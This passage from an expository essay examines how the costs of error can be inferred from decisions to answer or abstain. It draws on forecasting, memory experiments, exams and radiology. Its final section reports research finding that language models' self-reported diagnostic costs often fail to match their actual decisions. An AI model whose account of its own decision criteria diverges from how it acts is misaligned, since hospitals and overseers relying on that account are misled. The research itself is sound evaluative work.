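The third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. If 16 of 20 replies name Canberra, the estimated credence in that answer is 0.8. This measures how consistent the model is, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. The share also depends on the sampling temperature. A model that always outputs its most probable token will give the same answer all 20 times, whatever its credence.

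Suppose a model is indifferent between answering and abstaining when its token probability is 0.95, its verbal confidence is 0.9 and the share of matching replies is 0.8. The cost ratio is then 19, 9 or 4, depending on which measure we use. We could choose the measure that best predicts decisions it wasn't fitted to, but this mostly tests whether the measure ranks the questions correctly. A stretched version of it would predict the same decisions with a different threshold. An observer can fix the scale by checking how often answers at each level are right, but the resulting cost ratio is then based on accuracy, like Ana's 2.33.

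### Measuring credence before the choice

An observer should measure credence before the person or model has the option to abstain, because a blank contains no answer to have credence in, and because people may adjust their credence to fit what they have just done. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.75 in each of ten answers and tosses a coin to decide which to give. If she then reports 0.85 for those she gave and 0.65 for those she withheld, her decisions will look perfectly consistent with a threshold between the two. Simon and Mahan's jurors may have made a similar adjustment, since those who voted guilty gave higher probabilities of guilt if they had voted before reporting them.

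A penalty for errors can have a similar effect if Ana knows about it when she reports her credence, because it may make her cautious in her reports as well as in her decisions. If her reports fall as the penalty rises, her threshold will seem to respond less to the penalty than it does.

A better design has two stages. In the first, Ana must answer every question and give her credence, with no mention of blanks or penalties. In the second, perhaps a week later, she sees the same questions and may leave any of them blank. For a language model, the second stage can be a fresh conversation that does not include the first answers. Ana, however, may remember her earlier reports and try to be consistent with them, so the experimenter should also give the second stage to a group that skipped the first and check that both groups leave questions blank at about the same rate. Ana's credence in Canberra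 may also change during the week, which would make her first report a noisier measure of what she believed when she decided.

### Noise in the measured credences

Random errors in Ana's credences do more than blur the estimate, because they shift it in a predictable direction. Suppose each measured credence m is her actual credence plus an error unrelated to it. The *reliability* ρ is the share of the variance in the measured credences that comes from real differences between her credences. A measured credence far above the mean μ is probably there partly by luck, so the actual credence behind it tends to be closer to the mean. If we approximate this relationship with a straight line,

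average actual credence at m = μ + ρ(m − μ).

Ana is indifferent where her actual credence equals her threshold t. Setting the right-hand side equal to t and solving for m gives the threshold that the observer sees:

apparent threshold = μ + (t − μ)/ρ.

With a mean credence of 0.6, a true threshold of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.8, the apparent threshold is 0.6 + 0.15/0.8, or about 0.79. The inferred cost ratio is then 3.7 instead of 3.

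| Reliability | Apparent threshold | Apparent cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.767 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.788 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 |

The straight line is exact if the credences and errors both follow normal distributions. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so they can't be exactly normal, and the lower rows of the table are rough. The direction of the bias is more dependable. Noise pushes the apparent threshold away from the mean credence, so it makes Ana look more cautious than she is if her threshold is above the mean, and bolder than she is if it is below. If her threshold were 0.45, her true ratio would be 0.82 and her apparent ratio 0.70.

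To correct for this, the observer can measure every credence twice. If the errors in the two measurements are independent and equally large, the correlation between the measurements equals the reliability. Multiplying the distance between the apparent threshold and the mean by the reliability, 0.8, brings the threshold from 0.79 back to 0.75. Averaging four measurements per question also helps, raising the reliability from 0.8 to 0.94 and lowering the apparent ratio to about 3.2. Neither remedy works if Ana overstates her credence in the same way each time.

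Assigning each question the average credence for its group produces a different kind of error. If Ana's credences for a set of capitals scatter evenly around 0.7 and the observer assigns 0.7 to all of them, the assigned value still matches her average credence. The curve becomes flatter, but its indifference point stays roughly where it was.

### Missing outcomes

To learn how accurate Ana is at her threshold, the observer has to know which of her answers were right, but nobody can mark a question she left blank. Rambachan had the same problem with defendants whom judges detained, because nobody could observe what they would have done if released.

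Suppose Ana's indifference point is at a measured credence of 0.7. Of 100 questions at that level, she answers 50 and gets 42 right. If the observer assumes that she would have done equally well on the other 50, her accuracy is 84% and her cost ratio is 5.25. But she may have skipped those 50 because she had doubts about them that her reported credence didn't capture. If she would have gotten only 23 of them right, her accuracy is 65% and her ratio is about 1.86. The data alone are consistent with any accuracy from 42%, if she would have gotten all the skipped questions wrong, to 92%, if she would have gotten them all right.

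The two-stage design avoids this problem because Ana answers every question in the first stage. Without that stage, an examiner could require her to answer a random sample of the questions she left blank, then use her accuracy on those to estimate her accuracy on the rest.

Once we know her accuracy on all the questions, we can put limits on the threshold even without a credence for each one. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, derive such limits for a forecaster who predicts that something will or won't happen, using information that the observer can't fully see. The same reasoning applies to answers and blanks. Let Q be the share of questions that Ana answers and A the share on which her best guess is right. If she is calibrated, A is also her average credence. Every answer she gives has a credence of at least t, so A ≥ Qt. Her blanks have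 credences of at most t and her answers at most 1, so A ≤ Q + (1 − Q)t. Together,

(A − Q)/(1 − Q) ≤ t ≤ A/Q.

Suppose her best guess in history is right 60% of the time and she answers 80% of the history questions, so her threshold is at most 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In geography, her best guess is right 90% of the time but she answers only 70% of the questions, so her threshold is at least 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If she applies the same threshold in both subjects, her cost ratio is between 2 and 3. This method doesn't require asking her for any probabilities, but it does require assuming that she is calibrated in each subject.

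### Costs inferred from forecasts alone

Economic forecasters usually publish a number without the probabilities behind it. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, show how to estimate a forecaster's losses from errors using only the forecasts and outcomes. They assume that the forecaster used the available information as well as possible.

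Let e be the outcome minus the forecast. In the simplest version of the method, the loss from an error is α|e| if the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − α)|e| if it is below, where α is between 0 and 1. Let F be the probability that the outcome will be below the forecast. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by α per unit with probability 1 − F and increases it by 1 − α per unit with probability F. At the best forecast these effects balance, so α(1 − F) = (1 − α)F, which gives F = α. For example, a forecaster who considers a shortfall three times as bad as an equal excess has an α of 0.25, and chooses a forecast that the outcome will fall below only a quarter of the time. We can therefore estimate α as the fraction of outcomes that fall below their forecasts.

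The general version raises the size of the error to a power k and rests on the moment condition

E[V × (1(e < 0) − α) × |e|^(k−1)] = 0.

Here E is the average over many forecasts, 1(e < 0) is 1 if the outcome was below the forecast and 0 otherwise, and V is anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as last year's error. With k = 1 and V = 1, the condition reduces to the count. Other choices of V also test whether the forecaster used that information properly. If the forecaster used last year's error properly, it should not help predict whether this year's outcome will fall below the forecast, and a single α should satisfy the condition for every V.

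The working-paper version, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), applies this to forecasts of G7 government budget balances by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. For Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, the budget turned out better than the IMF's current-year forecast in 15 or 17 of 20 years. These counts correspond to α values of 0.25 and 0.15, respectively, so forecasting too small a deficit would be 3 or 5.7 times as bad as forecasting one too large. The estimate for France was 0.5, which means the two errors would be equally bad. Canada's was 0.65, which means forecasting too large a deficit would be worse. The OECD's current-year forecasts showed a significant asymmetry for Germany and Italy.

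For a country with only 20 forecasts, 15 of which had positive errors, a rough 95% interval for α runs from 0.06 to 0.44, which allows cost ratios from 1.3 to about 16. We can be fairly confident that the errors were lopsided, but much less confident about how lopsided the costs were.

Elliott and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts were rational. When they assumed that errors in either direction were equally costly, 36 of their tests rejected rationality at the 5% level. When they let the data determine α, only seven did. Part of this drop is automatic, because a model with a free parameter fits more easily and the simplest set of tests can no longer be run. But many forecasts that had looked irrational were consistent with a forecaster who minded one kind of error more than the other.

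The forecasts could also be biased because the forecasters' beliefs were wrong. Suppose the IMF's economists minded both kinds of error equally, but were too pessimistic about budgets and published the middle of the range they expected. The budget might then beat the forecast in 15 years out of 20, and the method would give an α of 0.25. Because the method assumes correct beliefs, it attributes any bias to the forecaster minding one kind of error more than the other. We would make the same mistake with Ana if we used her accuracy in place of her beliefs and called the result her attitude to errors.

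Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, prove that the standard tests of rationality cannot distinguish unequal costs from misuse of information. A rational forecaster with unequal costs can fail the tests, and one who misuses information can pass if the effect of unequal costs happens to cancel the mistake. They also studied 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. The tests rejected rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters when costs were assumed to be equal, but for only about 5%, the rate expected by chance, when costs were allowed to be unequal. They warn that with so few forecasts per person, the test that allows unequal costs would probably miss a good deal of irrationality. *Testable implications of forecast optimality* instead leaves the loss function unknown and makes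 assumptions about how the data behave.

Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, object that α would not reveal the costs even if the forecaster were perfectly rational. The method estimates a quantile, the point in the forecaster's range of expected outcomes that she chooses to publish, but many loss functions lead to the same choice. Replacing each forecast f and outcome y in the loss with ψ(f) and ψ(y), where ψ is any strictly increasing function, leaves the best forecast unchanged.

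In one family they use, ψ raises a number to the power b and keeps its sign. Suppose α is 0.5, so the forecaster publishes the median, and the outcome is 1.

| b | Loss from forecasting 0 | Loss from forecasting 2 | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | too low |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | too high |

All three forecasters would always publish the same numbers, though one would give up more than twice as much to avoid the low forecast as the high one, and another would give up three times as much to avoid the high one. The moment condition doesn't help separate them, because changing b only multiplies it by a function of the forecast. The forecaster knows her own forecast, so that function is another permissible V.

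Lieli and colleagues re-estimated α from IMF forecasts for France between 1980 and 2000. Their estimate fell from 0.46 at b = 0.25 to 0.33 at b = 3, with a standard error of 0.11, and they could not reject 0.5 at the 5% level for any value of b. Yet the loss functions for these estimates are asymmetric in different directions. The journal version of the original study had concluded that forecasters for some countries treated predicting too small a deficit as up to three times as bad as predicting one too large. According to Lieli and colleagues, this holds only if the loss depends just on the size and direction of the error, so that missing by one point is equally bad whether the deficit is 1% or 10% of national income. That assumption may be true, but it would need a separate argument because the forecasts can't show it.

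Ana's quiz does not have this second problem because her answer is either right or wrong. We don't have to assume relative costs for near misses. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that when only two outcomes are possible, loss functions that always lead to the same forecasts also imply the same cost ratio.

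## What costs of error have people's choices revealed?

Memory researchers have run experiments similar to Ana's two-stage quiz. They suspected that a witness's accuracy depends a lot on what the witness chooses to leave out. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, asked people how sure they were of each answer, then recorded which answers they withheld when mistakes cost money.

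### Volunteering or withholding an answer

In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. About half wrote their own answers, and the rest chose from five options. At first they had to answer every question and give the probability that each answer was right. Then they took the same test again and could skip any question without penalty. One group earned a shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, on a random sample of 15 questions. The other group also earned a shekel for each right answer but lost ten for each wrong one, and every answer counted. To maximize expected earnings, the first group should have answered only when the probability of being right was above 0.5, and the second only when it was above 0.91.

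The students' decisions followed their confidence closely. They gave an average credence of 0.89 to the answers they volunteered and 0.29 to those they withheld. Their confidence predicted whether they would volunteer an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The rank correlation between confidence and volunteering, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.97 for students who wrote their own answers and 0.93 for those who chose from options. The correlations between confidence and being right were 0.87 and 0.68 for the same two groups.

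To estimate a student's threshold, Koriat and Goldsmith tested each confidence rating she had used and kept the one that matched the most of her decisions. Suppose Ana rates her answers only 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, volunteers those rated 0.8 or higher, and withholds the rest. Any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8 matches all her decisions. The method records 0.8, which gives a cost ratio of 4, although any ratio above 1.5 and up to 4 would fit equally well. The method therefore tends to overstate students' caution.

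The best thresholds matched 92% of decisions. Students volunteered about half of their answers, so a rule that always predicted the same decision would have matched only about half of them.

| Group | Best threshold for earnings | Estimated threshold | Revealed cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, penalty of 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Five options, penalty of 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| Own answers, penalty of 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
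| Five options, penalty of 10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 7.3 |

Averaged over both formats, the threshold was 0.61 under the low penalty and 0.84 under the high one, which correspond to cost ratios of about 1.6 and 5.3. A tenfold increase in the penalty therefore raised the revealed cost only about threefold. The real response may have been even weaker, because noise in the confidence ratings pushes a high threshold higher, as does recording the top of the range.

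The students' caution also shows in the right answers they gave up. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for the high-penalty group's slightly better first-round performance, its members gave roughly three fewer right answers and three fewer wrong ones than the other group. With a penalty of ten shekels per error, it would have been worth giving up many more right answers to avoid the errors that remained.

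Part of the shortfall may arise because the experimenters promised that nobody would have to pay a net loss. Students who wrote their own answers under the high penalty averaged about 23 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones. A student with that record would have finished about two shekels below zero and owed nothing. A student who expects to end at or below zero loses nothing by making one more error, so a threshold below 0.91 might be a sensible response to the actual payoffs rather than a sign that she minded errors less than the stated penalty warranted.

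An earlier experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith used a much harsher rule, under which a single wrong answer cost a participant all her winnings. The loss from an error therefore grows with her winnings. If she expects to have won 20 shekels, she risks 20 to gain one more, and her threshold should be about 0.95. A quarter of the participants made no errors. Accuracy was 15 percentage points higher than with a penalty of one, but the share of all questions answered correctly was 13 points lower.

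### Misleading questions

In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed 30 questions that tend to mislead people with 30 ordinary ones and 30 very hard ones. An example of a misleading question is "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney. Thirty students wrote their own answers and lost one shekel for each wrong answer.

The students' average credence was about the same on ordinary questions (0.31) and misleading ones (0.32), but 28% of their answers to the ordinary questions were right, compared with only 12% for the misleading ones. Their average threshold was also about the same, 0.68 for ordinary questions and 0.63 for misleading ones, because they couldn't tell when they were wrong.

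Of the answers the students volunteered, 75% were right on the ordinary questions and 21% on the misleading ones. When a right answer earns one shekel and a wrong one loses one, an answer that is right 21% of the time loses 0.58 shekels on average. An observer who had only that success rate would infer a cost ratio of about 0.27 and conclude that the students hardly minded errors. The ratio inferred from their credences is about 1.7, and the two estimates differ this much because the students believed answers that were false.

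The same experiment also found a problem with measuring credence first. Half of the students answered every question and rated their confidence before the round in which they could skip, and the other half did the rounds in the reverse order. Those who began with the compulsory round had an average threshold of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the rest. This difference of 0.19 is nearly as large as the 0.23 difference between the two penalties in the first experiment, and it raises the cost ratio from about 1.3 to 3. Most of the difference came from the misleading questions, where the thresholds were 0.79 and 0.47.

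With 15 students in each order, we shouldn't rely on the exact figures, but a comparison with the earlier study supports the same conclusion. Participants in that study went straight to the version with skipping and volunteered 63% of their own answers and 80% of their answers to multiple-choice questions. The Haifa students who first had to answer everything volunteered 50% and 55%, with the same questions and payoffs. Rating their confidence 60 times may have made them more careful afterwards. If so, the two-stage design measures credence well but changes the decision.

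*No Special K!* (2007) used questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), an American college-admissions test, and deducted either 0.25 or 4 points for an error. It also collected people's best guesses on the questions they had skipped. Those guesses let one calculate separately how well people distinguish their right answers from wrong ones and how readily they answer. If a right answer earns one point, the two penalties correspond to thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. Many real exams have used the smaller penalty.

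### Guessing in exams

A common rule for exams with five options per question gives one mark for a right answer, deducts a quarter of a mark for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. With G = 1 and L = 0.25, the threshold is

t = 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

This is also the chance that a blind guess is right. Out of five blind guesses, a candidate can expect to gain one mark from one right answer and lose one mark in total from four wrong ones.

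Now suppose Ana can rule out some of the options and considers the rest equally likely. Guessing among the remaining options gains marks on average, so if she leaves the question blank, her cost ratio must be higher than the marks alone would make it.

| Options ruled out | Chance of guessing right | Average gain from guessing, in marks | A blank implies L/G of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
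| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 |

The marks set a ratio of 0.25. If Ana leaves a blank after ruling out one option, her ratio is at least 0.33, so an error must cost her at least a third more than the marking penalty. If she leaves a blank after ruling out three options, an error must cost her at least four times the penalty. The extra cost could be embarrassment, a dislike of gambles or anything else that makes a wrong answer worse than a blank.

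A candidate who wants only marks never has a reason to skip. Her credences in the five options must add up to 1, so her credence in the most likely one is at least 0.2. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, make the general point that under scoring formulas of this kind, answering is at least as good as omitting for a rational candidate who maximises her expected score. They add that the accompanying instructions usually discourage guessing. A candidate who leaves a blank may therefore be following the instructions.

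A blank may also mean that the test-taker ran out of time. The answer sheet doesn't record which options she had ruled out, so an examiner can't tell from a blank which row of the table applies. Real exams offer very large samples and real stakes, but they don't record test-takers' credences, which Koriat and Goldsmith had.

Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, had even less data: candidates' scores on the Turkish university entrance exam, which used the quarter-mark rule, but not their responses to individual questions. They could still learn about skipping because the number of blanks affects which scores are possible. In a section with 40 questions, a candidate who answers all of them can score 40, 38.75, 37.5 and so on, since each wrong answer in place of a right one loses 1.25 marks. With one blank, the possible scores are 39, 37.75, 36.5 and so on, each a quarter of a mark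 above a score in the first series. Each further blank shifts the scores by another quarter of a mark, so with five blanks they fall in the first series again. If far more candidates score 37.5 than 37.75, we can infer that leaving exactly one blank was much less common than leaving none or five.

They estimated a model of how candidates decide whether to answer from such patterns. Women and abler candidates were significantly more averse to risk, so they needed a higher chance of being right before they would answer. A weakness is that the model estimates both what candidates knew and how cautious they were from the same scores. Nobody asked the candidates how sure they were, so someone who knows a good deal but underrates her knowledge may look averse to risk.

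Other work assumes the cost of an error and predicts scores, rather than inferring the cost from people's choices. *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior* (Budescu and Bo, 2015) combines a standard model of how ability produces right answers with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains. In this analysis, penalties always hurt candidates more than they should, especially those who are averse to risk or loss. Harsher penalties also make the scores a more biased and variable measure of what people know.

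Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who developed prospect theory, estimated in 1992 that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. If we ignore the theory's other parts, a quarter-mark penalty would feel like losing 0.56 marks, and the confidence needed to answer would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. A candidate who had ruled out two options, leaving a one-in-three chance of being right, would then skip the question and give up a sixth of a mark on average. Her cost ratio would be 0.56, well below 1. Exams with this penalty therefore mostly measure people's willingness to act on weak evidence, a part of the scale that Koriat and Goldsmith's payoffs did not cover.

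### Women, men and blank answers

Much of the research on skipping questions compares women with men. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave practice questions from SAT history tests to 406 people in the Boston area and varied whether wrong answers lost marks. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one.

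The women knew as much as the men and were as confident, so a difference in credence does not seem to explain the gap. Baldiga also measured attitudes to risk, which accounted for less than half of it. The rest might reflect a stronger dislike of being wrong, but if the other measures were noisy, they would explain too little of the gap and this remainder would be too large.

In the condition without a penalty, some answers were probably close to blind guesses, with perhaps a 0.25 chance of being right. Since people still gave them, the loss from being wrong was at most about a third of the gain from being right. Any embarrassment about a wrong answer must therefore have been small when errors lost no marks. The extra caution under a penalty looks more like a tendency to give lost marks extra weight than a fixed cost of being wrong, which would also have been present without the penalty.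 However, people in a mathematics contest skipped questions even when an error lost no marks, which gives some reason to doubt this reading.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, studied about 10,000 multiple-choice tests from the Concurso de Primavera, a Spanish mathematics competition. For each contestant, a blank earned some points on half of the questions and scored the same as a wrong answer on the other half. Rewarding blanks penalises errors relative to abstaining, just as deducting points for errors does. Girls left significantly more questions blank than boys did when blanks earned points. Differences in mathematical knowledge can't easily explain this result, because each contestant answered under both scoring rules.

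Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that risk aversion was the main explanation of the gap after they accounted for both confidence and attitudes to risk. This conflicts somewhat with Baldiga's finding that attitudes to risk explained less than half of it. The two samples differ in age, subject and setting, and any measure of risk attitudes taken outside the test will capture only part of what people feel during it. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a scoring rule is neutral between the sexes only if it treats blanks and wrong answers alike.

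Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2021), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, go further and argue that women respond exactly as a risk-averse person should. On this view, women who answer "do not know" to questions about personal finance are not afraid of the question, and researchers who thought they were had mismeasured confidence. If this is right, blanks mostly reflect people's attitude to gambles in general and reveal little about the cost they attach to errors in particular.

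Results from the Turkish exam are hard to explain simply by saying that women attach a higher cost to errors. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (Atwater and Saygin, 2020) compared candidates in tracks that weight the parts of the exam differently. Women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track, but there was no significant difference in the other tracks. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on difficult questions. In literature, men skipped more than women.

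If women had a higher cost of error in every subject, the gap would not have reversed in literature. Women and men may instead differ in credence. If both have a threshold of 0.25, a woman who thinks her answer has a 20% chance of being right will abstain, while a man who gives the same answer a 30% chance will answer. Men were more likely to say that they were good at mathematics, but self-assessment explained only part of the gap. Candidates also chose their tracks, so we can't treat the tracks as random samples of women and men.

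### Radiologists

The studies below treat a radiologist's reading of a scan for signs of disease as a choice between two calls, positive or negative, with no option to abstain. In practice, she can also write a vague report or ask for another scan. Because the studies leave out these options, they estimate only the cost of missing a disease relative to the cost of a false alarm, not how bad she considers either error compared with saying nothing.

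*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied chest X-rays that radiologists at US veterans' hospitals had read for pneumonia. Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others, although patients were assigned to them almost at random. Radiologists may differ both in how much they mind missing a case and in how well they read X-rays. An observer who ignores differences in skill will mistake them for differences in preference.

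An example shows how to tell a difference in skill from a difference in how much someone minds each kind of error. Two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays from similar patients. The first calls 150 positive and misses 20 cases of pneumonia. The second calls 200 positive. If she were just as skilled and only more worried about missing a case, she would miss fewer than 20. If she instead misses 30, she has found ten fewer cases than the first radiologist and raised 60 more false alarms, whatever the true number of cases, as long as both had the same number. A radiologist as skilled as the first could not get that result, however much she minded each kind of error.

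Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it, so they could not all have been equally skilled. A miss meant that a patient whom the radiologist had cleared was diagnosed with pneumonia within the next ten days. In the fitted model, differences in skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

They estimated that radiologists treat a missed case as about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With that preference, a radiologist should call an X-ray positive when the probability of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 6.7), or about 0.13. If we treat a positive call as asserting and a negative one as abstaining, as we did for verdicts, the cost ratio is 1/6.7, or about 0.15. The estimated preferences varied fairly little among radiologists.

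Skill also affects how willing a radiologist seems to diagnose pneumonia. Suppose two radiologists have the same threshold of 0.13 and see the same faint shadow. The more skilled one puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.05, while the other, who is less able to judge, puts it at 0.15. Only the second makes the diagnosis, so she seems more afraid of missing a case. In the estimated model, less skilled radiologists call fainter signs positive, which is the right choice given what they can see.

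This account assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are and choose the best threshold for their skill. If a radiologist overestimates her skill, she will clear patients she ought to diagnose, and the model's estimate of how much she cares about missed cases will be too low. The size of the estimate also depends on assumptions about the distribution of what radiologists see in an X-ray. The 6.7 is not a direct measurement, unlike Koriat and Goldsmith's thresholds.

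Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, filled this gap by asking for the probabilities. Professional radiologists read past cases in an experiment, and for each possible disease they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Having both answers makes it easy to measure skill and preference separately. Radiologists are more skilled if their probabilities better match the diagnosis of a panel of experts, and the probability at which their recommendation changes reveals their preference. A radiologist who recommends follow-up at 0.2 but not at 0.1 treats a missed disease as between four and nine times as bad as a needless follow-up.

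The experiment also varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's prediction. The predictions did not consistently improve diagnoses, because the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and overlooked how much the two overlapped. These are mistakes of belief, but an observer who saw only the recommendations could easily have attributed them to the radiologists' attitude to missed disease. The main limitation is that the cases were old and no patient's treatment depended on the answer, so the same radiologists may make different recommendations in a hospital.

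### Differences between people and tasks

In every study that varied the penalty for an error, people's thresholds changed with it. The Haifa students became more cautious when an error cost ten shekels, and Baldiga's test-takers went from answering every question to leaving some blank. Neither study of radiologists varied the penalty, so we don't know whether their threshold would move if, for example, hospitals punished missed cases more severely. The figure of 6.7 may already reflect the threat of a lawsuit as well as concern for the patient.

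The memory experiments also show roughly how much people differ. Koriat and Goldsmith report averages, but their test of the difference between the two penalties implies that thresholds had a standard deviation of about 0.2 among students who faced the same penalty. One standard deviation either side of the average of 0.61 covers thresholds from 0.41 to 0.81, or cost ratios from 0.7 to 4.3. The spread among people facing identical payoffs thus seems to be as large as the shift in the average threshold when the penalty changed tenfold. The students' true costs must differ by less than this, because some of the spread comes from combining the two question formats and some from estimating each threshold from only 60 decisions on a coarse scale.

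Radiologists appear more alike than the Haifa students, perhaps because they share training and guidelines and see the same kind of patients. The students had no common training in when to admit that they didn't know the answer to a general-knowledge question. The model may also make radiologists appear more alike, because it can attribute differences in their diagnoses to skill.

A revealed cost would be most useful if it carried over between settings, so that we could measure it in a quiz and predict what someone would do at work. These studies offer little evidence that it does. The Haifa students had similar average thresholds for ordinary and misleading questions, but the averages could match even if the students who were cautious on one set were bold on the other. The Turkish exam data compare groups, not individuals, and the difference between women and men changed direction depending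 on the subject. No one compared the radiologists' decisions at work with their decisions in a quiz. Jurors' stated thresholds did not correlate even when Dhami asked the same people about the same standard in different ways.

To test whether costs carry over, an experimenter would have to estimate each person's threshold in two tasks, with credences measured in both, and see whether the same people are cautious in each. Errors of measurement would hide part of any connection. If the true correlation is ρ and the two estimates have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the expected correlation is

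ρ × √(r₁ × r₂).

If half of the variation in each set of estimates is noise, which is plausible for thresholds based on a few dozen decisions, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. An experiment would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, more than took part in either of Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments. More decisions per person would reduce the noise. If it fell to a fifth of the variation in each set, the same true correlation would appear as 0.48, and about 31 people would be enough.

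## Can language models report the costs they act on?

A hospital that wants a language model to help with diagnosis could ask it how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, but the answer is useful only if the model's decisions match it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested whether they match in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), the source of the three-action estimation method described earlier.

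The four diagnosis tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The models were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

### Comparing reports with decisions

Yamin and colleagues had a model read a short description of a patient and give the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, the model read the same description and said whether it could make a decision, and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. Saying it couldn't decide counted as deferring. The researchers then found the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best fitted all of the model's decisions on a task. Finally, they asked the model for these three costs, for the task in general and for particular patients.

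To score a set of costs, they combined the costs with the model's probability that each patient was ill, found the action with the lowest expected cost, and counted how often the model had taken that action. Suppose a model reports a cost of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill, either diagnosis has an expected cost of 0.8, so it should defer. If it instead declared the patient well, the reported costs don't match that decision.

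| Share of decisions matched | General report | Case-specific report | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All four models tended to describe a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated how bad deferring is. Jurors similarly described a false conviction as worse than their verdicts implied.

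### Is the comparison fair?

The fitted costs have an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests another kind of preference on choices left out of the fit. It fits a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' choices between pairs, and the rankings correctly predict 94% of the left-out choices on average. Overfitting is probably a small problem in the diagnosis study, because it estimates only three costs per task, and most of the published percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 patients per task.

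Near-constant deferral could distort the comparison much more. It could explain why the fitted costs match nearly all of GPT-5 Minimal's decisions on diabetes, as we saw earlier, and why the model's reported costs match none of them. If the model almost always defers, one misreported cost would be enough to produce this mismatch. Diagnosing illness can never cost more than a false alarm, so if deferring costs at least as much as a false alarm, the model should never defer, whatever the cost of a missed illness. Suppose it reports 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 1 for deferring. Deferring is never the best choice under these costs, so they match none of its deferrals. If it had reported 0.5 for deferring, they would match every deferral on a patient with a 10% to 50% chance of being ill.

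If we leave out diabetes and average the other three tasks, the fitted costs' lead over the general reports falls from 58 to 44 percentage points for GPT-5 Minimal, from 32 to 23 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 17 to 9 for GPT-5 High. For Llama, the general reports are then 2 points ahead.

Llama's case-specific reports do even better, matching more decisions than its fitted costs in every task except diabetes. In heart disease they match 68%, compared with 49.5% for the fitted costs. Fitted costs can match fewer decisions even on the data they were fitted to, because the fitting procedure selects the costs that make the decisions most probable, and these may not match the most decisions. For example, with ten choices between two actions, one set of costs might give seven of the choices a probability of 0.9 and the other three a probability of 0.01, while another set gives five of them 0.55 and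 five 0.45. The first set matches seven choices and the second only five, but the second makes the ten choices together nearly 2,000 times as probable.

Case-specific reports are also more flexible, because a model can give different costs for each patient, while the fit uses the same three costs for all of them. Neither describes Llama's decisions well, since each fails to match about four in ten. The near-tie therefore seems to show that Llama's decisions don't closely follow any fixed costs, rather than that Llama can accurately report the costs it acts on.

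The general report may also state an ideal rather than describe the costs the model acts on, as with some jurors' stated standards. To get the report, Yamin and colleagues told the model that it was helping to design a decision support system and asked what the relative costs "should be".

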